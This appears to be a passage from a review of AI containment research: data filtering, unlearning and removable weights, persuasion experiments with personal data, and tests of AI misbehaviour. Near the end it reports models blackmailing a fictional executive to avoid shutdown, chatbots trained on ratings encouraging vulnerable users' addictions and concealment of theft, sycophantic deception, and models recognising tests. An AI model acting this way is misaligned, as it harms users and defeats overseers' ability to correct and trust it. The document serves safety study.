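O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did test this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly its weights), on 550 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They targeted knowledge related to biological weapons and measured it with public questions about biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

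The filter used by O'Brien and colleagues first checked each document against a list of suspicious terms, which a language model had drawn from 24,453 papers on the subject. Documents with two or more of these terms went to a classifier, which decided whether to keep them. More than nine in ten documents never reached the classifier, so the whole process used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training.

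When the filtered models judged each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general ability. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing biology by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training had withstood.

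They did not claim that 10,000 steps is a lot in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more, and they thought the real obstacle would be finding good text to train on. The set of questions and papers they used had cost its makers over $200,000. Another of their tests matters more for containment, which is concerned more with the developer's own later training than with thieves. They fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, as a company might fine-tune a model on its own documents. The filtered models regained none of the removed knowledge, whereas a safeguard added after training quickly stopped working.

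### Unlearning and removable weights

Filtering requires a new model every time the list of unwanted subjects changes, whereas unlearning alters a finished model. Developers collect a forget set, which contains what the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains what it should keep. They adjust the weights until the model does badly on the forget set and about as well as before on the retain set. Some methods make the model less likely to produce the wording of the forget set. Others, such as circuit breaking, the safeguard that wore off in the Wikipedia test, disrupt the internal signals that the forget set produces.

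Unlearning often stops a model from using knowledge but leaves much of it in the weights, so a little further training can make it usable again. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) proposes a method that is harder to reverse. It lists manipulation among the dangerous skills that models learn from their training text, and cites several studies in which researchers easily reversed specialised unlearning.

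A third method controls where in the model the unwanted knowledge is stored during training. It is meant to compensate for the mistakes classifiers make when filtering data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier built by O'Brien and colleagues could catch 98% of hazardous biology only by flagging more harmless documents than hazardous ones. Classifiers that judge whole documents also miss unwanted material inside documents on other subjects.

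Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of a network for biology and trained it on English Wikipedia. They sorted the articles into three groups:

- Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights.
- For a sample of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off, so that the model learned to manage without them.
- The remaining articles could change every weight, as in ordinary training.

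After training, they set the reserved weights to zero, which deleted what the model had stored there.

The method tolerates labelling errors because the network tends to store new knowledge where it already stores similar knowledge. Once the labelled articles have shaped the reserved weights, biology that the classifier missed mostly changes those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a smaller experiment, trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish went unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Among models with 8 million to 64 million parameters, larger ones leaked less.

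In the Wikipedia experiment, the model knew less biology than filtered models that were equally good at other subjects. Reaching that level in other subjects took about 5% or 6% more computing power than ordinary training. Shilov and colleagues then measured how much further training each model needed to become as good at biology as a model with nothing removed.

| How the biology was removed | Steps of further training to recover it | Biology text used |
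|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 50 | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million tokens |
| Deleting reserved weights | 350 | 92 million tokens |

Shilov and colleagues regard the work as a proof of concept because the model had only 254 million parameters and they judged its knowledge by how well it predicted biology articles. A single training run yields both a complete model and a reduced one, which would be useful for containment if it also worked at larger scale. A company could in principle run its helpline on the complete model and write its code with a version from which knowledge of people had been removed.

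### When the conversation supplies what training left out

All three methods act on the weights, but a language model also uses the information in its context. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions generated from the abstracts of biology papers. The closed-book version gave models only the question, while the open-book version added the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well in the open-book test although they had never learned the subject. Shilov and colleagues expect the same weakness in their own method.

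Circuit breaking did better here because it disrupts the processing of biology regardless of its source. Models with this safeguard often failed to give an answer that was in the text they were given. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining circuit breaking with filtering. Every combination failed when they fine-tuned a model on the removed subject and also gave it the abstract.

Of the three studies' results, this is the most damaging for a system that is supposed to know nothing about people. A model gets a virology paper only if someone provides it, but any conversation with a person gives it a sample of human behaviour. If the engineer from the earlier example pastes in a long argument between colleagues and asks for a summary, the text can show the assistant which appeals worked on whom. A search tool would supply much more information about how people behave.

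The open-book test measured only whether a model could find an answer in a short passage, not whether it could build a working knowledge of biology, still less of human nature, from a few pages. A model with no knowledge of human behaviour might understand little of the colleagues' argument. But to summarise the argument, it would need some understanding of what they wanted, and if a developer leaves it that understanding, it has the means to learn more about people.

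### Why human behaviour is harder to remove than biology

O'Brien and colleagues think the successful experiments worked because they removed precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training text. They contrast these results with *Safety Pretraining*, in which Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful writing. The models in that study were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones, and O'Brien and colleagues found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better. They suggest that filtering can remove facts but is less effective against propensities, such as a readiness to be abusive, which a model can show without precise knowledge.

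Knowledge of human behaviour is common in training data and seldom precise. Even comments in computer code contain it, as when a programmer apologises for a poor fix and explains that a manager set a tight deadline. A list of terms for filtering out such knowledge would have to include common words such as "because" and "sorry", along with most people's names.

If 60% of a 500-billion-token corpus shows people wanting, fearing or deciding something, a filter that finds 98% of this material would discard more than half of the corpus and still leave 6 billion tokens about people. The 60% is a guess, and the 98% is generous for so vague a subject. The remaining text would be twenty times as much as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to teach their models the missing biology. The Wikipedia test would also have a different result, because Wikipedia contains so much about people that fine-tuning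 on it would restore what the filter had removed.

Reserved weights work better than filtering when some documents are missed, but they require text that the developer is sure is free of the unwanted subject. Shilov and colleagues could find this easily because biology made up only 3.7% of their corpus. Human behaviour might make up most of a corpus. The reserved weights would then have to hold most of what the model had learned, and deleting them might leave it barely able to process text.

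Removing only sales manuals, fraudsters' scripts and guides to interrogation is more realistic. These texts are fairly rare, and a classifier could probably recognise them. Removing them might make a model less practised at manipulation. But it would still know that people dislike losing money and trust their friends, and it could use this to work out much of what the texts teach.

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no attempt to filter persuasion, manipulation or social reasoning out of training text, or to make a model unlearn them as bodies of knowledge. The claims below about human behaviour therefore rely on related experiments.

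Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for the weights needed for theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes. In a typical test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and does not look inside. A model passes if it can say both what the bag contains and what Sam thinks it contains. The researchers estimated how much each weight mattered to such tests and identified those that mattered most. From these they excluded the weights that mattered most to language in general, then overwrote the rest, in some cases as little as 0.001% of all the model's weights.

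Theory-of-mind scores fell sharply when Wu and colleagues altered a very small set of weights, but most of the models also did worse on a test of general knowledge and understanding and had trouble copying out a passage accurately. The weights turned out to be closely tied to how these models keep track of word order. In models that track order differently, Wu and colleagues found no small set of weights with this effect, and one such model's theory-of-mind scores rose after the same change. The weights probably support something that social reasoning and many other abilities need, rather than storing what a model knows about people, so the result is weak evidence that developers could remove social reasoning alone with such a small change.

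Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, came closest to unlearning manipulation. They worked with two models that reason in writing before they answer. Asked a factual question neutrally, these models often gave the right answer, but they would agree with a user's mistake if their instructions told them to keep the user happy. Tang and Khanna collected questions on which the model changed its answer in this way. They wanted it to answer under pressure as it had originally answered without pressure:

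P_new(answer | question, pressure) = P_original(answer | question, no pressure)

The obvious way to achieve this is to train the model to reproduce, under pressure, the reasoning and answer it gave without pressure. This removed nearly all the deception but also taught the model to ignore its instructions. It no longer followed harmless formatting requests or kept secrets it had been told to keep. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness. Their own method trains the model to start its reasoning by noting the pressure and deciding not to give way to it, and also to follow harmless instructions. On questions kept out of training, deception fell from 50–67% to 1.0–2.5%, and the model followed instructions about as well as before.

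The repair was shallow, since ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive examples could restore most of the behaviour. It also left the model's understanding of people intact. The repaired model can still tell what the user hopes to hear, and now states this openly in its reasoning. The version with context blindness is closer to the containment proposal because it had learned to overlook what people wanted from it, but it then failed to carry out their reasonable requests.

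Two other papers suggest that methods developed for facts may not suit behaviour. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) treats the removal of dangerous knowledge and the removal of toxic language as separate problems, because models represent the two differently. It describes earlier work in which training a model to prefer polite answers left most of the internal patterns behind toxic language in place, and the model only learned to bypass them. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026) deals with narratives, which a model can retell in endless different words. Existing methods could make a model retell a chosen narrative less often. But most tests of unlearning look for facts or specific capabilities, and testing reworded versions of the same question is not enough to show that a narrative has been removed. A test for the removal of human psychology would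 face the same difficulty on a larger scale. A model might fail every question about how people weigh losses against gains and still write "you'll lose your place on Friday" when that would persuade someone.

### Removing text about AI systems

Developers can also filter out what people have written about AI. Stories and research papers often describe AI systems that deceive their makers or resist being switched off, and a language model may base its behaviour on these descriptions when it plays the role of an AI assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that differed only in its content about AI.

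Tice and colleagues trained four models. The first was trained on ordinary text. For the second, they used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, which affected 9.3% of the documents in the main stage of training. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. For one model, these documents described AI systems behaving badly, and for the other, systems behaving well when the stakes were high. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served the system at the expense of the people in charge. They had written the invented documents to match the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks, so the textbook scenarios are a better test of whether the effect spreads to situations the documents didn't cover.

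| Training text | Bad action chosen, article scenarios | Bad action chosen, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding favourable text helped far more. A model given both treatments did about as well as the one given only favourable text, so filtering added little to the combination. Part of the difference remained after the models were trained to be assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Filtering lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by about one percentage point, and adding favourable text lowered it by two to four.

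The models were small and chose between two written options, so the results show which action a model predicts for an AI assistant, not what a capable system would do with real power. The results do fit the distinction that O'Brien and colleagues drew, because choosing between a good and a bad action is a propensity, and adding good examples worked better here than removing bad ones. Many of the favourable documents described a system that considers a harmful action and decides against it. A developer applying this to manipulation would write about assistants that recognise how they could exploit someone and choose not to, which requires the model to understand exploitation.

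Filtering may still be the better tool for technical writing about AI that a model could misuse. Tice and colleagues point out that detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model infer when someone is watching. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe effective strategies for deception or sabotage by AI systems. Like the biology in the filtering experiments, this material is technical and makes up a small part of the training text, so a filter has a reasonable chance of keeping it from a model that is still trained on other writing about people.

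## Whether personal data makes an AI system more persuasive

A developer can leave a model's general understanding of people in place and still keep it from learning who a particular operator is. How much this protects her depends on how much more persuasive facts about her would have made the model. The cleanest test is to have one model argue with two similar groups of people and give it facts about the people in only one group. Few researchers have done this. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed had explicitly built personalisation into a model's messages.

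Research on microtargeting, which means fitting political messages to particular groups or individuals, had produced mixed results before language models could write the messages. By 2024 the worry was that microtargeting could be automated. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) ran four studies of what they called a potential "manipulation machine", which would infer people's personalities and fit political advertisements to them.

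### Debates with and without personal details

The most often quoted figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid 900 Americans to debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side for ten minutes against another participant or OpenAI's model GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

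Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of winning greater agreement than a human opponent without it. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Here the event is that a participant ends the debate above a given level of agreement with the opponent. If that has a 50% chance of happening, the odds are 1, and an 81.2% increase makes them 1.812:

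new probability = 1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) ≈ 64.4%

That is a rise of 14 percentage points, but personal data did not produce all of it, because the comparison changes the debater as well as the data. GPT-4 without personal data already had odds 21.9% higher than a human's. Dividing one result by the other isolates the effect of the data:

1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.487

new probability = 1.487 ÷ (1 + 1.487) ≈ 59.8%

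The table converts all four comparisons the same way. A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of values consistent with the data.

| Comparison | Change in odds | A 50% chance becomes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data, against a human without | +81.2% | 64.4% | 55.8% to 72.3% |
| GPT-4 without personal data, against a human without | +21.9% | 54.9% | 45.6% to 63.9% |
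| Human with personal data, against a human without | −15.7% | 45.7% | 36.6% to 55.2% |
| GPT-4 with personal data, against GPT-4 without | +48.7% | 59.8% | 49.3% to 69.5% |

Only the last row bears on whether a developer should withhold personal data from a model. Its interval runs from just below 50% to almost 70%, so the data might have made no difference or a very large one. The original paper reported a statistically significant advantage for GPT-4 with personal data over GPT-4 without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim after a calculation error was found. The corrected P value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if personal data had no effect, is 0.07, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Salvi and colleagues attribute the lack of significance to the small number of debates, 150 for each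 of the four combinations of opponent and data, and now accept that this comparison alone cannot establish that personal data helped.

The larger figure, 81.2%, is still cited as the effect of personalisation, including in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which describes a consensus that personalisation plays a decisive role. Part of that figure comes from replacing a human debater with GPT-4, so it overstates the benefit of limiting what an AI system knows about people.

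### Personal data compared with other ways to add persuasion

A much larger set of experiments gives a more precise estimate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

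Hackenburg and colleagues varied personal data in three ways:

- They added the participant's starting score to the model's instructions, along with the participant's own written explanation of it.
- They fine-tuned models on earlier conversations, about half of which came with the same information and nine further facts, including age, party, political knowledge and trust in AI.
- They used a reward model, a separate program that predicted which of 12 or 20 candidate replies would persuade the participant most. Half of the time, this program could see the personal data when it chose.

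Across all three methods, personal data added 0.43 points, with a confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the same kind of conversation without personal data had an effect of 8.5 points, so the data made the models about 5% more persuasive. No method added more than one point in any of the studies. Several other changes added more, as the table shows.

| Change | Points added | Effect before the change |
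|---|---|---|
| Giving the system personal data | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Letting a reward model pick replies, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Ten times the computing power in training (predicted) | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Letting a reward model pick replies, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending one message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 | 6.9 |

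Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that further training matters more than personalisation. The gap is wide for open models, which anyone can download and retrain, but for commercial models the researchers' own persuasion training added only 0.2 points more than personal data did. The developers' ordinary training seems to matter a great deal, since two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size but trained differently were 3.5 points apart.

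The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, so personal data added about as much as one or two more claims. Two strategies centred on the listener were less persuasive than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. In deep canvassing, the model drew out the participant's views before arguing. In moral reframing, it tied its case to the participant's values.

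The debate results give the chance of ending above some level of agreement, whereas the British study gives a change in average agreement. A rough conversion is possible if final ratings form a bell curve. Raising the average by 0.43 points then lifts the share of people above the old average from 50% to 50.7% if the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 25 points, or to 51.1% if it is 15. Both spreads are assumptions, but either way the rise is about one percentage point, compared with about ten in the debates.

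A rise of one point lies well inside the interval from the debates, 49.3% to 69.5%, so the two studies do not contradict each other. The debates involved too few people to distinguish a small effect from a large one. The British study involved far more people and found a small effect.

### Why the effect might vary

Chance could explain the whole gap, but the experiments also differed in ways that could have made personal data more useful in the debates. One difference is how much the model could write. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. They found no meaningful difference in its writing style with and without personal data, and they suspect that the data changed which points it raised. A model limited to two sentences has to choose an argument, and knowing that the other person is a retired teacher may help it choose well. This knowledge may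 matter less when the model can write several paragraphs, because it can make many arguments and the reader may find one that appeals to her.

Neither study tested this explanation, but it matters for containment because some designs limit a system to short answers so that it has less room to persuade. If short answers make the choice of argument more important, they may also make personal data more useful to the system. A developer who caps the length of replies would then have more reason to withhold facts about the reader.

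The debates also required participants to argue for an assigned side, and in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, they tended to finish more attached to that side. In the British study, participants only chatted about an issue, and models moved them by 8.5 points even without personal data. Personal data may help more when people have just committed themselves in writing to the opposite view, as an operator roughly has after telling the system "no" and explaining why.

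GPT-4's advantage over human debaters was clear on questions about which Americans held weak or moderate opinions. On questions that provoked strong opinions, the estimate was still positive, at 64.2% higher odds, but the interval ran from −14.7% to +216.1%. These results compare GPT-4 using personal data with humans who lacked it, so they cannot show which topics the data itself helped on.

### What kind of data the models received

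Most of the experiments used demographic and political facts, which are of little use for predicting what would persuade a given person. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested how much such facts help when a model writes a single message. Hackenburg and Margetts recruited participants online and had GPT-4 write messages of about 200 words on four issues: digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO and renewable energy. Some messages drew on up to nine of the reader's demographic and political attributes, some drew on false attributes, and others made the best general case.

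Tailored messages raised support by an average of 4.83 percentage points and general ones by 6.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. Tailored messages about China did clearly worse than general ones, raising support by 7.29 points compared with 11.94. Tailoring to nine attributes worked no better than tailoring to one. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have written for a stereotype. A model given only the information that its reader is a 60-year-old Democrat will probably write for the average older Democrat, who may have little in common with that reader.

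Messages tailored to false attributes raised support by only 3.12 points, about half as much as general messages. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar pattern when language models and people wrote appeals for donations. Falsely personalised appeals consistently raised less than the others, while correctly personalised appeals beat general ones in only one of its two studies. The paper attributes the better result to a closer match between the writers and recipients of the messages.

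In principle, a developer could protect operators by giving a system false facts about them. A system that wrongly believed the engineer was a nervous newcomer might choose arguments that don't persuade her. But the false facts would also make its ordinary help worse, and she would probably correct the mistake while talking to it.

In two studies on controversial American political issues, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that neither microtargeted messages nor messages that drew people into an exchange were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results do not show that personalisation cannot work. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with critics who warned against reading their 2024 result that way. Hackenburg and Margetts had tested one model and one way of prompting it, and they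 expected later experiments to find some advantage.

The British study went beyond demographics by giving models people's own explanations of their views. These explanations are probably closer than demographics to what an assistant would find in an engineer's messages, but they still added less than a point. None of these experiments gave a model a fact like the manager's reprimand over the last delay in the earlier example. Salvi and colleagues expect stronger effects from psychological attributes such as personality traits, but their experiment did not include any.

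### What a model picks up during the conversation

A model given no personal data can still infer facts about people from what they write in a conversation. The experiments therefore measure how much supplied facts add to what the model infers.

The 0.43-point figure is the right one for a developer deciding whether to hide an operator's profile, because hiding the profile leaves the conversation intact. It doesn't measure the value of everything a model knows about a person, since the model can also adapt to what the person says. To measure that, researchers would have to prevent the model from adapting, for example by having it follow a script. Holding a conversation instead of sending one message added 3.60 points with GPT-4.5. Some of that gain may come from adapting to the person, and some must come from having more time and more text, but researchers cannot separate these effects using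 this comparison.

An AI system's ability to infer facts about a person during a conversation does not explain every case where supplying personal data had little effect. In the 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, GPT-4 wrote a single message and had no conversation to learn from, so supplied facts should have helped most, but they gave no measurable advantage. More likely in this case, basic demographic facts are of little use for persuasion, or GPT-4 used them badly.

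### How persuasive models are without tailoring

Newer models are more persuasive than GPT-4, and their advantage does not seem to come from personal data. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders in text conversations with 6,923 people. None of its four experiments compared a model that had personal data with one that lacked it. In the three experiments on political attitudes, the researchers told the models to persuade by supplying information. The models moved people's views by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that discussed a non-political topic.

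| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paid participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |

The human debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them in advance and could win up to £1,000. For the last row, they returned to practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In most of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. Paying close attention to the individual therefore had no measurable benefit, although this finding relies on the persuaders' own reports of their approach.

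Limiting how much the AI could write affected its persuasiveness far more than personal data did. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to about 50 words a message and delayed each reply by about a minute and a half, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, which still left it as persuasive as the coached human debaters. That drop is about ten times what personal data had added in the 2025 experiments. The models and methods differ, so the ratio is only rough, but it suggests that a developer who wants a less persuasive assistant should first look at how much it writes.

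In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, those who had talked with Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked with canvassers from a fundraising firm gave 6.6 pence more. Claude's instructions were to explain concretely what a donation achieves, which requires facts about the charity but not about the donor.

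When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to donate. This decline is an important limit for political campaigns but matters less for containment, because if an operator widens a system's permissions for an afternoon, the damage may be done before she changes her mind.

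*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still describes the evidence on personal data as divided, with some tailored messages beating general ones and large studies finding that tailoring adds little to a strong general prompt. It also describes recent experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality during conversations about charity. This changed how much people trusted and empathised with the chatbot, but did not consistently change their donations. An operator who trusts a system may check its work less carefully, so her trust could matter even when her opinion does not change.

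### From survey participants to operators

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, were paid and had nothing to protect. An operator knows that the system might try to influence her, and her job may include refusing its requests. Training and suspicion could make her harder to persuade than a stranger with a mild opinion on housing policy. But she may deal with the assistant every day for a year, while the participants usually talked for about 15 minutes at most. Over that year, the system could learn what she responds to, even if it had no personal data about her at the start.

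Repeated attempts change the arithmetic. Suppose that an operator has a 1% chance of giving way each time the assistant asks for more access, and that the attempts are independent. Over 100 attempts, the chance that she gives way at least once is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If personal data raised the odds by 48.7%, as in the central estimate from the debates, her chance of giving way each time would rise from 1% to about 1.5%, and her chance of giving way at least once in 100 attempts would be 77%. With an effect as small as the one in the British study, the chance over 100 attempts would be about 64%. In both cases, most of the risk comes from the number of attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a refusal can put someone on her guard and repeated requests can wear her down. But the example suggests that limiting how often a system may ask for more access would protect operators more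 than hiding their profiles.

An average can also hide large effects on a few people. An average gain of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in fifty moved by more than 20 points because the model found something that mattered to her. Containment has to work even for the operator who is easiest to persuade, at the time she is most susceptible. Some models have learned in training to single out susceptible people, and a system that did this could persuade them while barely changing the average.

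These experiments mainly test persuasion, and most of the personal data in them could only help a model choose an argument. In one condition of the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, and it was no more persuasive than when told to use facts. But lying about housing policy is very different from exploiting a person's fears. Manipulation uses personal data differently. The system in the earlier example could use the engineer's calendar to time a request for the hour before a release, and a blackmailer needs one damaging fact and hardly any skill in argument. Researchers could not ethically test such manipulation on volunteers with real secrets, so the small effects they have measured are weak evidence of how dangerous such facts would be.

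## Keeping facts about operators and users from the system

Researchers can study more harmful uses of personal facts by inventing the people. In tests that went much further than the persuasion experiments, AI systems encouraged simulated users' addictions and blackmailed fictional executives. These tests show what a system may do with facts about a person when it has a reason to use them, but they are a poor guide to how often that would happen in an ordinary office.

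### Learning whom to target

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used a language model to play the users. In each round, the simulated users rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the chatbot to write more like the top sixteenth of the conversations and less like the bottom sixteenth, and began another round with the new version.

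In one of four settings, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who described a problem such as gambling or drinking. Its input also included notes on each user's age, job, history and character, formatted like a commercial assistant's memory. Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the habit. Their notes contained hints that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, while the other users' notes contained hints that they made their own decisions.

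Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' habits while still giving the others proper advice. One trained model told a pharmacist with a lottery habit that selling medicine from her pharmacy was a kind of loan against future winnings, and advised her to watch the stock count so nobody would notice. With 2% of users gameable, the chatbot scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language as before training.

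The obvious remedy is to remove the notes. Williams and colleagues tried this, along with other changes, in a population where half the users were gameable.

| What set gameable users apart | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|
| Clear hints in the user's message, no notes | Harmful behaviour, faster than with the notes |
| Faint hints in the user's message, no notes | Struggled to tell users apart after one message, but not after two |
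| Nothing at first, because both groups opened identically | Harmful behaviour in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with others |
| Only a favourite colour in the notes, red or blue | Harmful behaviour, faster than when the notes hinted at gullibility |

The colour result shows that a developer who removes only the facts that look sensitive from a profile can leave others that identify gullible users just as well. The chatbot learned faster from a favourite colour, which nobody would think to remove, than from a description of the weakness itself. Williams and colleagues suspect that notes about gullibility made the model more careful, so it took longer to learn that harmful advice earned good ratings. Real people's favourite colours presumably don't indicate how gullible they are, but their job titles or the hours at which they write might.

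The result for identical openings is more encouraging. Without advance information, the chatbot often picked the wrong people, and those mistakes cost it ratings. How much they cost depends on how rare the susceptible people are. Suppose the chatbot went on singling out 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others. When half of all users are gameable, 79% of the people it singles out really are susceptible. When 2% are, the figure is:

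0.75 × 0.02 ÷ (0.75 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.98) ≈ 7%

The chatbot would encourage about 13 people who aren't susceptible for every one who is, and training on their ratings would probably stop this. This is only a rough guide, because a chatbot trained on such a population might learn to wait for clearer signs. But it suggests that withholding facts in advance can protect a small susceptible minority, at least in short conversations.

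Developers already withhold similar facts about the paid annotators who judge a model's answers. Williams and colleagues point out that the model usually has no information about the individual annotator, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. This protection weakens when annotators chat with the model themselves, because the conversation reveals information about them.

None of the users in these experiments was real, and Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. They found the same kind of harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, which are up to three times as large. They also cite a study with real people by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead their evaluators about factual and coding questions. The stakes in that study were lower, and the models had less information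 about the evaluators than the models in Williams and colleagues' experiments had about users, whose notes they could read.

### Blackmail from a company mailbox

*Agentic Misalignment*, a study that Anthropic published in 2025, is the best-known test of what a system does with private facts. The experimenters set up models from several companies as email agents at a fictional firm. According to The Decoder, the agents could read sensitive company data and send messages without human oversight. In one scenario, the agent, which had no instructions to act maliciously, learned that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an extramarital affair.

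The leading models often threatened to reveal the affair unless the manager cancelled the shutdown. In a text-only version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 did so 96% of the time. Fortune (2025) reported the same rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta.

The scenario's design explains part of these rates. According to Fortune, the experimenters built it to leave a model only two real options, accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail. A real assistant could usually raise its objection with someone else, and a damaging fact seldom appears beside the shutdown notice in a real mailbox. The results show that models could recognise leverage in ordinary company mail and use it, but not how likely a particular company's assistant is to do so.

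Rates also varied widely between models. In xplorer1's independent rerun with seven smaller models, *Agentic Misalignment in Sub-Frontier Models*, Gemma 3 12B blackmailed the executive 28% of the time and Ministral 8B 18%. Llama 3.1 70B, which is far larger than either, did so 3% of the time, and three models never did. Blackmail occurred only when the model faced both a conflict with its goal and a threat to its existence.

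That variation removed the reason for blackmail but kept the means. Nobody seems to have published the opposite test, which would keep the conflict and the threat but remove any mention of the affair from the mailbox. An agent that had never read about the affair could not threaten to reveal it, but nobody knows whether it would look for another weakness, make one up, or politely ask the manager to reconsider.

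Anthropic instead trained its models not to misuse such facts. *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, although the emails still reveal the affair. Training a model on examples in which it resisted similar temptations had a surprisingly small effect, lowering the rate of misbehaviour across three such tests from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the examples so that the model also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user, not the model, faced the dilemma and the model gave advice.

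A perfect score may partly reflect a model's ability to recognise the test. Anthropic declined to give full results for these scenarios in the document it published with Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust that it would behave the same way in a real emergency. In *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic concedes that its audits can't yet rule out every case in which Claude would choose catastrophic action.

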